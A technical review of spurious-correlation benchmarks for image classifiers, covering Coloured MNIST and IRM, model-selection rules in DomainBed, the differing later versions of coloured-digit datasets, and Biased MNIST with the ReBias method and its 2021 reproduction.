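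They also swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour had the same relation to the label in every environment and the digit's relation changed. The swap makes no difference in the two-bit model, where each feature is a bit, but it matters for a network, because colour is much easier to read than digits. IRMv1's average result fell most clearly below ERM's when colour was the stable feature and the split network was used. The failure was generally harder to see with the logistic loss, though it was again more evident when colour was stable.

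These experiments support the theory, but the predicted failure is strongest in networks close to the idealised model and weaker in the kind of network people had been using on the task. Although the failure is a real defect of the objective, the difficulty of choosing hyperparameters has probably caused more problems in practice.

### Tuning with the test environment in view

Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks with many random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment was highest. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky's team chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. Ramé and colleagues describe the winning IRM schedule, which keeps the penalty weight low until step 190 of 501 and then raises it sharply.

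The penalty weight λ must be above a lower limit, roughly 87 in the two-bit model, and below an upper limit that comes from having finite data. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the upper limit with three environments that all have label noise of 0.25. They then shift the noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the colour errors by similar amounts, to imitate the random variation in a real sample. The digit's relation to the label now differs slightly between environments, so the digit rule is no longer exactly invariant and linear IRM always predicts zero. At moderate λ, IRMv1 makes nearly the same predictions with the shifted numbers as with the exact ones, but as λ increases it jumps abruptly to the zero predictor. More data makes the random differences between environments smaller, so λ can safely be higher. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

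Kamath and colleagues' 100 random runs on the original task show that IRM's good result was not purely a product of tuning. But a user still has to choose one network. They chose the run with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments, with λ fixed at a million, and its test loss was notably higher than that of always predicting zero.

This could happen because, at that λ, a gradient of 0.01 in one environment adds 100 to the objective, while the ordinary losses of two reasonable networks differ by less than 1. The ranking then depends almost entirely on tiny differences in the penalty. With 25,000 images in each environment, for example, chance alone could produce gradients of nearly 0.01.

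Later work also used the tuned settings. Ramé and colleagues evaluated their method, Fishr, with the schedule that Arjovsky and colleagues had selected for IRM, and say that an earlier method, V-REx, was evaluated the same way. Using the same network and schedule for every method makes the comparison between the penalties cleaner, but it also means that information from the reversed test influenced all of the results.

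### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four creators, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods under identical conditions. The first version contained nine training methods and seven datasets, including Coloured MNIST. For each method and each held-out test environment, they trained 20 networks with random hyperparameters, and repeated the whole study three times. They set aside a fifth of each environment for choosing among the 20 networks and compared three ways of choosing.

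- Training-data selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images pooled from the training environments.
- Leave-one-environment-out selection trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, averages over all such splits and retrains with the best settings.
- Test-data selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limit its advantage by allowing only one look at the test data for each of the 20 settings and no early stopping.

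Each of the three environments serves once as the test environment, and the other two are the training data. The columns give the colour error of the test environment.

| Selection rule | Method | Test on 0.1 | Test on 0.2 | Test on 0.9 (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training data | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
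| Leave one environment out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Test data | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Test data | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

When models are selected using training data, IRM and ERM get the same score on the reversed test, which is also what a pure colour classifier would get. All nine methods score between 10.0% and 10.5%. When models are selected using test data, IRM reaches 65.2%, close to the original result and more than twice ERM's score.

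The three rules choose from the same random search, so the 55-point difference between IRM's two scores comes from the rule. The search produced an IRM network that mostly ignored colour, but training-data selection did not choose it. On the pooled training images, a colour classifier is 85% accurate and a perfect digit reader is 75% accurate, so a rule that maximises accuracy on those images will choose the colour classifier over the network that IRM was designed to find. DomainBed drew λ from 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half the draws were below the threshold of 87 from the two-bit model. The networks trained with those values were probably close to ERM, and training-data selection had many of them to choose from.

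### Why the other two columns are near 73%

The first two columns provide very little evidence about shortcuts. When the test environment has a colour error of 0.2, the training environments have errors of 0.1 and 0.9. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, which averages to 50%, so colour carries no information in the pooled data and ERM learns the digit. When the test error is 0.1, the training errors of 0.2 and 0.9 average to 0.55. Colour then very weakly predicts the opposite label and is far less useful than the digit. In both cases ERM comes within about two and a half points of the 75% ceiling.

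Many papers report only the average over the three columns, which hides this. A method that reads digits well and follows colour completely in the third column averages about (73 + 73 + 10) / 3 = 52%. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 existing methods under training-data selection, of which 20 average between 51.3% and 52.1% and the other averages 56.2%. Those 20 methods almost certainly all failed on the reversed test, and the differences among them are mostly noise in how well the networks read digits.

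Leave-one-environment-out selection scores low for a different reason. With only two training environments, each network trains on one and is validated on the other. Suppose their colour errors are 0.2 and 0.9. A network trained on the first learns to follow colour and gets about 10% on the second. A network trained on the second learns to go against colour and gets about 20% on the first. A network that has learned nothing gets 50% on both, so the rule favours settings under which training fails. IRM cannot help because it relies on differences between environments, and each network trains on only one. The scores just under 50% in the first two columns fit this explanation. For the reversed test, the two training environments resemble each other, so the rule selects networks that follow colour, as training-data selection does.

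With test-data selection, C-DANN scored 40.5% on the reversed test. It belongs to the family of methods that match features given the label, which Arjovsky and colleagues conceded might do as well as IRM. MMD, which matches feature distributions without regard to the label, scored 50.2%, and the other methods apart from IRM scored between 28.8% and 37.4%. IRM therefore found the digit more reliably than its competitors within 20 random trials, but the size of its lead is less certain. Wang and colleagues list test-selected scores of 28.7% for ERM and 58.5% for IRM on the same split, and their IRM score is about seven points lower than the one in the first DomainBed results.

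### Other penalties and balanced batches

Several later methods also compare environments, but not in the same way as IRM. V-REx, by Krueger and colleagues, penalises the squared difference between the environments' training losses. On the two-bit model, this works where linear IRM fails. For predictors of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the loss can be equal in two environments with different colour errors only if w₂ is 0 or w₁ is 1/a. Predictors with w₁ = 1/a always have a loss at least as high as the digit rule's, so V-REx selects the digit rule at any level of label noise. However, V-REx makes a stricter assumption than IRM, that a good predictor has the same loss in every environment. If one environment contained more illegible handwriting, a good digit reader would have a higher loss there, and V-REx would wrongly penalise it.

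For each training image, Fishr computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change with each weight of the network. It measures how much these gradients vary between images within each environment, and penalizes differences in this variance between environments. Ramé and colleagues show that part of the penalty is the difference between the environments' mean squared errors, so Fishr contains a version of V-REx. The table gives their results with IRM's tuned settings, averaged over ten runs.

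| Method | Training environments | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr, final classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% |
| Fishr, all but the classifier | 65.6% | 73.8% |

The gap between IRM and V-REx is within the run-to-run variation of about 1.5 points, so the theoretical advantage of V-REx makes no visible difference at this level of label noise. The best test score, in the last row, is less impressive than it looks because that network does 8.2 points better on the reversed test than in training, whereas a network that ignored colour would score the same on both. Going against the colour on about a tenth of the images would explain the difference, since this raises the score on the reversed test. On greyscale digits, IRM scores 66.1% and ERM 71.0%, so leftover reliance on colour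 does not fully explain why IRM falls short of the 75% ceiling.

Ramé and colleagues also ran DomainBed using test data to select models. Average accuracy over the three splits was 68.8% for Fishr, 67.7% for IRM, 67.0% for V-REx and 57.8% for ERM. The first three are indistinguishable, given standard errors of more than one percentage point.

All these methods need someone to divide the data into environments, although Ramé and colleagues note that an algorithm can also try to infer the division. Wang and colleagues instead use the environments to change the training batches. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The network also receives the label, so the numbers should encode information that the label doesn't provide, which in this task is mainly colour. They then pair each training image with one that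 has the other label and, as nearly as possible, the same odds of each label given those numbers. If the matching were perfect, colour would be independent of the label within each batch, and ERM would have no shortcut to learn.

Balancing the batches is one of the few methods to make progress on the reversed test with training-data selection. It raised ERM from 10.0% to 37.6%, IRM from 10.2% to 31.1%, and CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across environments, from 9.9% to 57.2%. These scores are well short of 75%, and IRM's has a standard error of 8.6 points. Balancing partly removes the colour cue from the training batches, so fewer candidate networks classify by colour and a poor selection rule does less harm.

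### Can any rule choose the digit without seeing the reversal?

IRM's defenders have a good argument that IRM is not to blame for the score of 10.1%. The score comes from selecting models using only training data, which assumes that test images resemble training images, and Coloured MNIST was built to violate that assumption. Nothing in the training images reveals that the link between colour and label will reverse, and without the reversal the colour classifier would be the better choice.

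Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept much of this. They write that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that it always requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, which nobody can test in advance. They conclude that whoever proposes a method should also propose a way to select its hyperparameters, and that a method without one is incomplete, but they do not claim that training-data selection is the right rule. In the meantime, they accept test-selected scores, provided that researchers label them as such and give every method the same limited access to the test data. By that standard, 65.2% against 30.0% is a legitimate comparison, and it favours IRM.

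The defenders' reply is weaker than it may seem. IRM's original claim was that the difference between 80% and 90% is enough to show that colour is unreliable. If a training objective can use that difference, a selection rule should be able to use it too, for instance by preferring networks with a low penalty. Kamath and colleagues tried roughly this rule, and it chose a bad network. A better-designed rule might work, perhaps with a more moderate λ or a separate set of images for measuring the penalty. Until someone shows that it does, IRM has an objective that favours the digit but no dependable way to recognise, from training data alone, when a network has learned it.

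Even a perfect rule would rest on an assumption about unseen environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with infinitely many training environments, whose colour errors cover every value between 0 and 0.3. The label noise is 0.1 in all of them, so the digit always has the same relation to the label. Outside that range of colour errors, the label noise changes, and so does the digit's relation to the label, which no amount of data from the training environments would reveal.

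Someone who deploys a classifier can often label a few images from the new setting. In the reversed environment, 50 labelled images would be enough to distinguish a colour classifier, which would get about 5 of them right, from a good digit reader, which would get about 37. Test-data selection is a reasonable model of that situation, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who has labelled test images could also train on them.

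## Different datasets that share the name Coloured MNIST

Many datasets are called Coloured MNIST, including the 2019 task of Arjovsky and colleagues. The datasets differ in which digits form the classes, how many labels are wrong, how strongly colour predicts the label, and which colours appear in the test set. Ordinary training (ERM) scores 0.9% on one version and 90% on another, so a score means little without knowing how the dataset was built.

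### Ten colours for ten digits

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim et al., 2019) and *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) introduced a second family of coloured digits in the same year as the original. Both kept the ten digits as ten classes and gave each digit its own colour. They drew each image's colour from a normal distribution centred on its digit's colour, rather than setting a match probability, so every 3 has a slightly different shade. Colour alone identifies the digit when the spread is small, but a larger spread makes the shades of different digits overlap.

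This kind of training set has no deliberate counterexamples. An image is ambiguous only when its shade happens to fall near another digit's colour. The spread of shades therefore does not translate directly into a cue strength ρ. Finding ρ requires measuring how often the best guess from colour alone is right.

In *Learning from Failure*, Junhyun Nam and co-authors (2020) again used match probabilities, giving between 95% and 99.5% of the training images the colour assigned to their digit. In a set of 60,000 images, that would leave between 3,000 and 300 counterexamples. Bahng and colleagues also used ten colours, but put them on the background and called the dataset Biased MNIST.

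These ten-class versions have no flipped labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score 100%. A colour-only classifier scores 10% on their cue-neutral tests, the same as on the original reversed test, but with ten classes 10% is what random guessing would score.

### Two classes

The recent two-class versions look more alike, which makes them easier to confuse.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) stays closest to the original. It keeps the same classes and 25% of flipped labels, but uses one pooled training set of 30,000 images instead of two environments. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) trains on three of the four combinations of label and colour and tests on the fourth.

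*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini, 2026) flips no labels and uses a single training environment. The paper is about an alternative to backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's weight updates, and the coloured digits are a side experiment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the colour error differs between training environments. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses only the digits 1 and 8.

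| Version | Classes | Flipped labels | Cue strength in training | Training environments | Coloured part | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0–4 against 5–9 | 25% | 0.8 and 0.9 | 2 | digit | reversed, 0.1 |
| Jo and colleagues | 0–4 against 5–9 | 25% | 0.8 | 1 | digit | reversed, 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0 against 1 by their description, probably 0–4 against 5–9 | probably 25% | about 0.8 for red, 1.0 for green | 1 | digit | one group, colour always wrong |
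| Safaai and colleagues | two | none | 0.85 | 1 | digit | reversed, 0.15 |
| Zhou and colleagues | two | about 7% at most (inferred) | differs by 0.4 between environments | several | digit | changed colour link |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 against 8 | none | 0.9 stated, 0.95 by their counts | 1 | digit | 0.1 stated, about 0.56 by their results |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | ten digits | none | set by the spread of shades | 1 | digit | cue-neutral |
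| *Learning from Failure* | ten digits | none | 0.95 to 0.995 | 1 | digit | cue-neutral |

The next table compares the ERM scores with those of two hypothetical classifiers, one that follows only the colour rule from training and one that reads every digit correctly. The hypothetical scores can be calculated from how each dataset was built, except for the task of Zhou and colleagues, where the third column gives the score of a real network on greyscale images.

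| Version | Colour only | Digit only | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 10% | 75% | 17.1% |
| Jo and colleagues | 10% | 75% | 12.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0% | 75% | 0.9% |
| Safaai and colleagues | 15% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 56% | 100% | 76.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 500 images | – | 82.0% (greyscale) | 69.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2,000 images | – | 93.0% (greyscale) | 90.0% |

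In three of the other versions, plain ERM scores above the original's 75% ceiling.

### Clean labels reverse the preferred rule

Colour is as reliable in the training data of Safaai and colleagues' task as in the original, where the cue strength averages 0.85 across the two training environments. The reversed tests are also similar, with cue strengths of 0.15 for Safaai and colleagues and 0.1 for the original. Yet ERM scores 82.8% on Safaai and colleagues' test and 17.1% on the original's, mainly because the original has flipped labels.

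In the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues, with a cue strength of 0.85, ERM follows colour when label noise is above 15% and the digit when it is below. The model therefore predicts that ERM follows colour on the original dataset, which has 25% label noise, and the digit on the clean-label version, which has none.

The clean-label network still uses colour to some extent. When Safaai and colleagues removed the colour from the test images, its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 91.2%, so about half of its errors on the reversed test seem to come from colour and the rest from misread digits. This shortcut is much milder than the original because the network already relies more on the intended feature, which leaves little for a better training method to correct. Safaai and colleagues say that their task differs from the 2019 one in both respects and call it "ColoredMNIST-style".

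### More images help only if the digit is the better predictor

Zhou and colleagues report that ERM scores 69.0% with 500 training images and 90.0% with 2,000. The original Coloured MNIST has 50,000 training images, but the extra images do not help ERM because colour predicts the training labels more accurately than digit shape does.

Zhou and colleagues must use a different task, because their greyscale network reaches 93.0% accuracy, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were flipped. At most about 7% of them can be. Colour is also a weaker predictor in their task. The colour errors of their training environments differ by 0.4, so the average error is at least 0.2 if there are two environments of equal size. If the training labels are as clean as the test labels, the digit is then the better predictor, and more images help the network learn to recognise it.

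The greyscale scores allow a rough split of ERM's 21-point improvement between 500 and 2,000 images. The greyscale network gained 11 points by recognising digits better, and the other 10 points come from ERM's gap to it shrinking from 13 points to 3. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about such gaps because the greyscale network receives a different input. They also trained a network on the coloured images while suppressing colour information. It scored 74.5% with 500 images and 91.5% with 2,000, between ERM and greyscale at both sizes.

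When they also raised the difference in colour error itself from 0 to 0.8, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 54% to 76% and IRM's from 61% to 84%. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that invariant learning needs diverse environments. Their theory does support that conclusion, because in one of their models no amount of data can identify the invariant feature if all the environments are alike.

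The digit results are weaker evidence for it, since a larger difference also weakens the shortcut. If the colour error rates of two equally large environments differ by 0.8, they average between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data. ERM then improves without comparing environments. IRM's seven-point lead at a difference of 0 is also odd, because its penalty cannot separate colour from digit when the environments are identical. The lead probably comes from something else, such as tuning or a general regularising effect of the penalty.

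### A reversed test that was nearly neutral

Ye and colleagues write that colour matches the class in 90% of their training images and 10% of their test images, but this seems inconsistent with the numbers they report.

They count 6,398 red and 344 green images of the digit 1, and 325 red and 5,526 green images of the digit 8. Colour matches in 11,924 of these 12,593 images, or 94.7%. They give only accuracies for the test set, but the group sizes can be inferred from these. MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones and 974 eights. If 506 of the ones were green and 428 of the eights were red, every accuracy they report, for both ERM and their own method, comes out right to the second decimal. Colour then matches in 1,175 of 2,109 test images, or 55.7%.

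Both figures would follow if the code gave an image the matching colour with probability p and otherwise picked one of the two colours at random. Half of the random picks also match, so p = 0.9 gives a cue strength of 0.95 and p = 0.1 gives 0.55. If the code worked this way, the test was close to cue-neutral.

The difference affects the average accuracy but not the worst-group accuracy, which is 3.7%, for red 8s. With the same accuracy in each group, ERM would have scored about 52% on a test with a true cue strength of 0.1, instead of the reported 76.3%. The network recognised 82.8% of green 1s, so it relied much more on red as evidence of a 1 than on green as evidence of an 8.

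The choice of digits also makes the task easier than the original, because a 1 and an 8 look very different, while the original's class 0–4 contains five unrelated shapes. Ye and colleagues say they picked the pair for its clear contrast and expect similar results from other pairs, such as 0 and 7.

### Testing on a single group

Kim and colleagues report the lowest ERM score, 0.9%. They describe the task as telling 0 from 1, with green zeros as the test group. They report 29,000 training images and 8,966 test images, but MNIST contains only 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images of these two digits.

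The counts do fit the dataset of Jo and colleagues, and the two papers share three authors. Half of that dataset's 30,000 training images have label 0, and a fifth of those are green, which gives 3,000. Kim and colleagues have 2,998 in their held-out group. The test set should contain about 9,000 such images, and they have 8,966. Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group, also gets 73.1% in both papers when it has labelled images from all four groups. That score is plausible if a quarter of the labels are flipped, but strangely low for telling a 0 from a 1. The description of the task as 0 versus 1 is therefore probably a mistake, and the task probably uses all ten digits.

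ERM's 0.9% score is weak evidence about ERM, because removing the green images with label 0 leaves every green training image with label 1, whatever its digit. The best possible classifier for those training images would call every green image a 1 and score 0% on the test group. The competing methods also receive the 2,998 held-out training images without labels, yet the best of them reaches only 7.5%.

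The full test of Jo and colleagues is easier, and ERM averages 12.9% on it, with 3.4% in the worst group. That average is lower than the 17.1% on the original, although colour is slightly less reliable in their training set (0.8 against an average of 0.85), so the network or the training recipe must also matter.

Jo and colleagues also made a version that leaves the training images upright but rotates by 90 degrees all red test images with label 1, which make up about 45% of the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy falls from 73.1% to 65.9%. LISA, which trains on blends of images, falls from 73.3% to 42.9%. These drops don't show that either method went back to using colour, because a classifier that ignored colour could also fail on rotated digits.

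### What a paper must report

A reader can compare two results on coloured digits only if both papers give the following.

1. **The number of images for each label and colour**, in training, validation and test, counted after any label flips. A stated "90%" can mean 0.9 or 0.95, as the digits 1 and 8 show, and four counts settle the question.
2. **How the labels arise.** This means which digits form each class, what share of labels the designer flips, whether this includes the test labels, and whether colour follows the label before or after the flip.
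3. **What the method and the person tuning it know.** IRM knows which environment an image comes from. Group DRO knows the colour and label of every training image, and Jo and colleagues tuned it on 10,000 validation images in which colour was neutral. Its 73.1% and IRM's 66.9% therefore come from different problems, even though both tasks have the same ceiling of 75%.
4. **A greyscale score**, from the same network with the same number of training images. Without it, nobody can separate poor digit reading from reliance on colour, least of all with only 500 images.
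5. **How the average weights the groups.** Jo and colleagues define it by the group sizes in training, but an ERM network that follows colour would then average about 80%. Their 12.9% fits the mix of the test set.
6. **What the error bars mean.** Safaai and colleagues give 82.81 ± 0.72, where 0.72 is the standard error of eight runs. The standard deviation, which Arjovsky and colleagues report, would be about 2.0.

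## Biased MNIST: ten background colours and an adjustable correlation

In Biased MNIST, one number sets the difficulty. Bahng and colleagues built the dataset in 2020 with the ten digits as ten classes and no flipped labels, and varied only the cue strength ρ. Ordinary training scores 89.1% on the cue-neutral test at ρ = 0.99 and 10.4%, barely above guessing, at ρ = 0.999. (A later dataset with several cues in each image has the same name.)

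### The construction

Each digit has its own background colour. An image of a 3 gets the colour of the 3s with probability ρ and each of the other nine colours with probability (1 − ρ)/9. Most pixels of an MNIST image are background, so the colour covers more of the image than in tasks that colour the digit. Bahng and colleagues made four training sets, with ρ at 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999, and ran two tests on each trained network.

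Biased MNIST has two tests. In the cue-neutral test, ρ is 0.1. Bahng and colleagues describe the other test, which they call "biased", as having the same cue strength as the training set, but the scores suggest that every image in it has the matching colour. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the published code, which includes a network that can use little besides colour. At ρ = 0.85, this network scored 99.8% on the "biased" test and 15.5% on the cue-neutral one. It would have scored about 85% on a test with the same cue strength as the training set. The "biased" score therefore seems to measure accuracy only on matching images, where any network that has learned the colours gets close to 100%.

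### From 600 counterexamples to 60

The table shows what each cue strength means for the 60,000 training images, next to the accuracy of ordinary training. The third column assumes batches of 256 images, as Bahng and colleagues used.

| Cue strength | Counterexamples | Batches without any | Loss left by colour alone | Cue-neutral accuracy | Accuracy on mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
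| 0.990 | 600 | 8% | 0.078 | 89.1% | 88% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 28% | 0.042 | 72.1% | 69% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 46% | 0.027 | 33.4% | 26% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 77% | 0.010 | 10.4% | 0.4% |

The last column gives the ordinary network's accuracy on images without the matching colour, calculated as (score − 10) / 0.9. In the cue-neutral test, a tenth of the images have the matching colour by chance and the network gets practically all of those right, so the rest of its score must come from the other nine tenths. Halving the counterexamples from 600 to 300 lowers accuracy on the non-matching images by 19 points, and removing another 120 lowers it by a further 43.

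The fourth column helps to explain the drop. The usual classification loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right digit. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of 2.30. The best classifier that uses only colour gives the matching digit probability ρ and splits the rest evenly, so its average loss is

−ρ · ln ρ − (1 − ρ) · ln((1 − ρ)/9).

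At ρ = 0.99, a network that uses only colour can reduce its cross-entropy loss to 0.078, which is 96.6% below the initial loss. At ρ = 0.999, the reduction is 99.6%. Learning the shapes of the digits can remove only the loss that remains.

The network can also fit the 60 counterexamples without learning the shapes. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (*Bias In, Bias Out?*, 2026) count 531,210 weights in the network that Bahng and colleagues designed for this task, and that is probably enough to memorise 60 images. Sixty random counterexamples would also leave about 46 of the 90 mismatched combinations of digit and colour without a training image.

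Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, trained ordinary networks at many cue strengths and compared their answers with both the digit and the colour. At moderate strengths the answers matched the digit on nearly all training images. Near the top of the range this reversed quickly, and at 0.999 the answers followed the colour almost completely. The networks relied on colour most in the first epochs (passes through the training data), but those trained with a weaker cue could still stop relying on it later. The counterexamples drive this change. When there are too few, their effect is apparently too weak or comes too late, especially as Bahng and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth every 20 epochs.

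At 0.997 the network seems to be close to that point. The 33.4% has a standard error of 12.1 points over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Some networks must have learned much more about the digits than others from the same kind of training set. At the other three correlation strengths, the standard error is below two points.

### ReBias: training away from a colour-only network

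Bahng and colleagues designed Biased MNIST to test their method, ReBias. Instead of colour labels, ReBias needs a second network whose architecture limits it to the colour cue.

The main network, f, has four convolutional layers with 7 × 7 kernels, so each of its final features can depend on a region of at least 25 × 25 pixels, nearly the whole image. The second network, g, is the same except that its kernels are 1 × 1. It processes every pixel separately and averages the results over the image, so it can detect which colours are present but not how they are arranged. It scores exactly 10% on the cue-neutral test at all four cue strengths. The average still carries some information about the digit, because it depends on how much of the image the digit covers. This may be why g scored 12.7% to 15.5% in Chakraborty and Das's runs with ρ between 0.95 and 0.85.

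ReBias trains f to classify the digits while keeping its features statistically independent of g's. The measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which works on pairs of images. For a batch of m images, it takes every pair i and j and gives a similarity score to f's two outputs, which is highest when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. It does the same for g's outputs. After subtracting each image's average similarity to the batch, this gives one table of numbers K for f and another, L, for g. A simple version of the measure is

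HSIC(f, g) = (1/(m − 1)²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ

The sum is large if the pairs that are similar for g are also similar for f. With unlimited data and the similarity score that Bahng and colleagues use, HSIC is zero only if the two outputs are independent. For training, they use a version of the formula that corrects a systematic error in small batches.

A 3 may by chance receive the background of the 7s. Its batch contains about 25 images of 7s with the same background, and g gives the 3 and these 7s nearly the same output. To lower HSIC, f has to give the 3 a different output from the 7s. The batch also contains about 25 ordinary 3s, which g gives a different output from the odd 3, and f lowers HSIC by giving all the 3s the same output. Each counterexample therefore produces about 50 pairs that push f towards relying on the digit.

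The full objective is

minimise over f: L(f) + λ · max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g · L(g) ]

where L is the classification loss and both weights, λ and λ_g, are 1. Training alternates on each batch. One step changes f to reduce its loss plus HSIC, and the next changes g to reduce its own loss while increasing HSIC. The second step keeps g accurate on the colours and makes it track f as closely as it can, so f cannot lower the penalty just by encoding colour in a different way.

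Bahng and colleagues prove that if both networks are linear with a single output and the inputs are normally distributed, independence means that the two weight vectors are perpendicular, with the angle measured relative to the covariance of the inputs. They have no such theorem for nonlinear networks, but they show the effect on artificial points with two coordinates, one for the cue and one for the core feature. An ordinary network trained on perfectly correlated data classified 55% of the cue-neutral points correctly, compared with 89% for one trained with ReBias.

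However, independence is an odd target for this dataset. At ρ = 0.99 the digit and the colour agree on 99% of the training images, so even a network that reads only the digit gives answers that are strongly statistically dependent on the colour. Barbano and colleagues derive a formula that measures this dependence from 0 to 1. For a perfect digit classifier, it gives 0.97 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.996 at ρ = 0.999. HSIC can therefore be zero on the training data only if f stops classifying well, so the penalty partly works against the classification loss. For example, HSIC pushes apart pairs of 3s on their usual background, while the classification loss pulls them together.

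### The comparison at each cue strength

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with two earlier methods, RUBi and LearnedMixin, which also use the 1 × 1 network g. RUBi, developed for visual question answering, uses g's output to rescale f's class scores during training, so that f learns mostly from counterexamples and little from images g already classifies correctly. LearnedMixin, developed for language tasks, combines the predictions of both networks during training, so that f only has to correct g's errors, and uses f alone at test time.

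The table gives cue-neutral accuracies with standard errors over three runs.

| Cue strength | Ordinary training | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 ± 0.5% | 12.1 ± 0.8% | 13.7 ± 0.7% | 22.7 ± 0.4% |
| 0.997 | 33.4 ± 12.1% | 50.2 ± 4.5% | 43.0 ± 1.1% | 64.2 ± 0.8% |
| 0.995 | 72.1 ± 1.9% | 78.2 ± 0.7% | 90.4 ± 0.4% | 76.0 ± 0.6% |
| 0.990 | 89.1 ± 0.1% | 88.3 ± 0.7% | 93.6 ± 0.4% | 88.1 ± 0.6% |
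| Average | 51.2% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

ReBias is clearly the best at the two strongest settings. At 0.995 it trails RUBi by 14 points and LearnedMixin by two, and at 0.990 it is a point below ordinary training. Its overall lead of 2.5 points over RUBi combines large gains and large losses, so it depends on which four cue strengths are averaged. The lead is also smaller than the effect of changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In an appendix, the average for what appears to be ReBias rises from 61.9% to 68.0% with a different optimiser, AdamP.

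A fifth method, HEX, scored between 10.8% and 24.7%, far below ordinary training at every correlation strength except 0.999. HEX removes features that describe texture, which it measures by how grey levels co-occur in neighbouring pixels. A uniform background colour has no texture in that sense, so HEX's definition of the cue does not cover it.

### Accuracy by digit and colour

For ρ = 0.997, Bahng and colleagues also split the cue-neutral accuracy into a 10 × 10 grid of digits and colours. Each cell contains the same number of test images, so the average of all 100 cells is the cue-neutral score, and the average of the ten diagonal cells, where digit and colour match, is the "biased" score.

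An ordinarily trained network is accurate on the diagonal and poor elsewhere, as expected if it follows colour. RUBi and HEX improve some off-diagonal cells but not others. ReBias improves the off-diagonal cells fairly evenly and stays accurate on the diagonal. LearnedMixin also improves them, but its accuracy on the diagonal is close to zero.

The averages can be used to calculate how far LearnedMixin overshoots. At a correlation of 0.997 it classifies 6.7% of the matching images correctly and about 55% of the mismatched ones. At 0.990 it classifies 33.6% and about 94% correctly. Its accuracy on mismatched images at 0.990 is slightly better than RUBi's (93%) and clearly better than ReBias's (87%), which the cue-neutral average hides. The likely cause is that g gives the colour's digit a high score throughout training, so f doesn't have to. Once g is removed, f tends to predict any digit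 except the one associated with the colour. It still uses colour, but in the opposite direction, and would fail on ordinary images, where the colour usually matches.

### The 2021 reproduction

Chakraborty and Das reran ordinary training, RUBi and ReBias with the original code, three times each, and added four weaker cue strengths.

| Cue strength | Counterexamples | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
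|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 48.6% | 35.5% | 62.0% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 73.0% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.990 | 600 | 88.1% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| 0.980 | 1,200 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.950 | 3,000 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 0.900 | 6,000 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.850 | 9,000 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

Chakraborty and Das write that their results are within 1% of the original values. That is roughly true for ReBias, whose scores differ by at most 2.2 points, but not for the competing methods. Ordinary training at a correlation of 0.997 scores 15 points higher than in the original paper, and RUBi at 0.995 scores 25 points lower. In their runs, RUBi scored below ordinary training at three of the four original correlations and matched it at the fourth, so its wins over ReBias in the original paper did not recur. Chakraborty and Das used the same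 implementation as the original paper and do not explain the difference.

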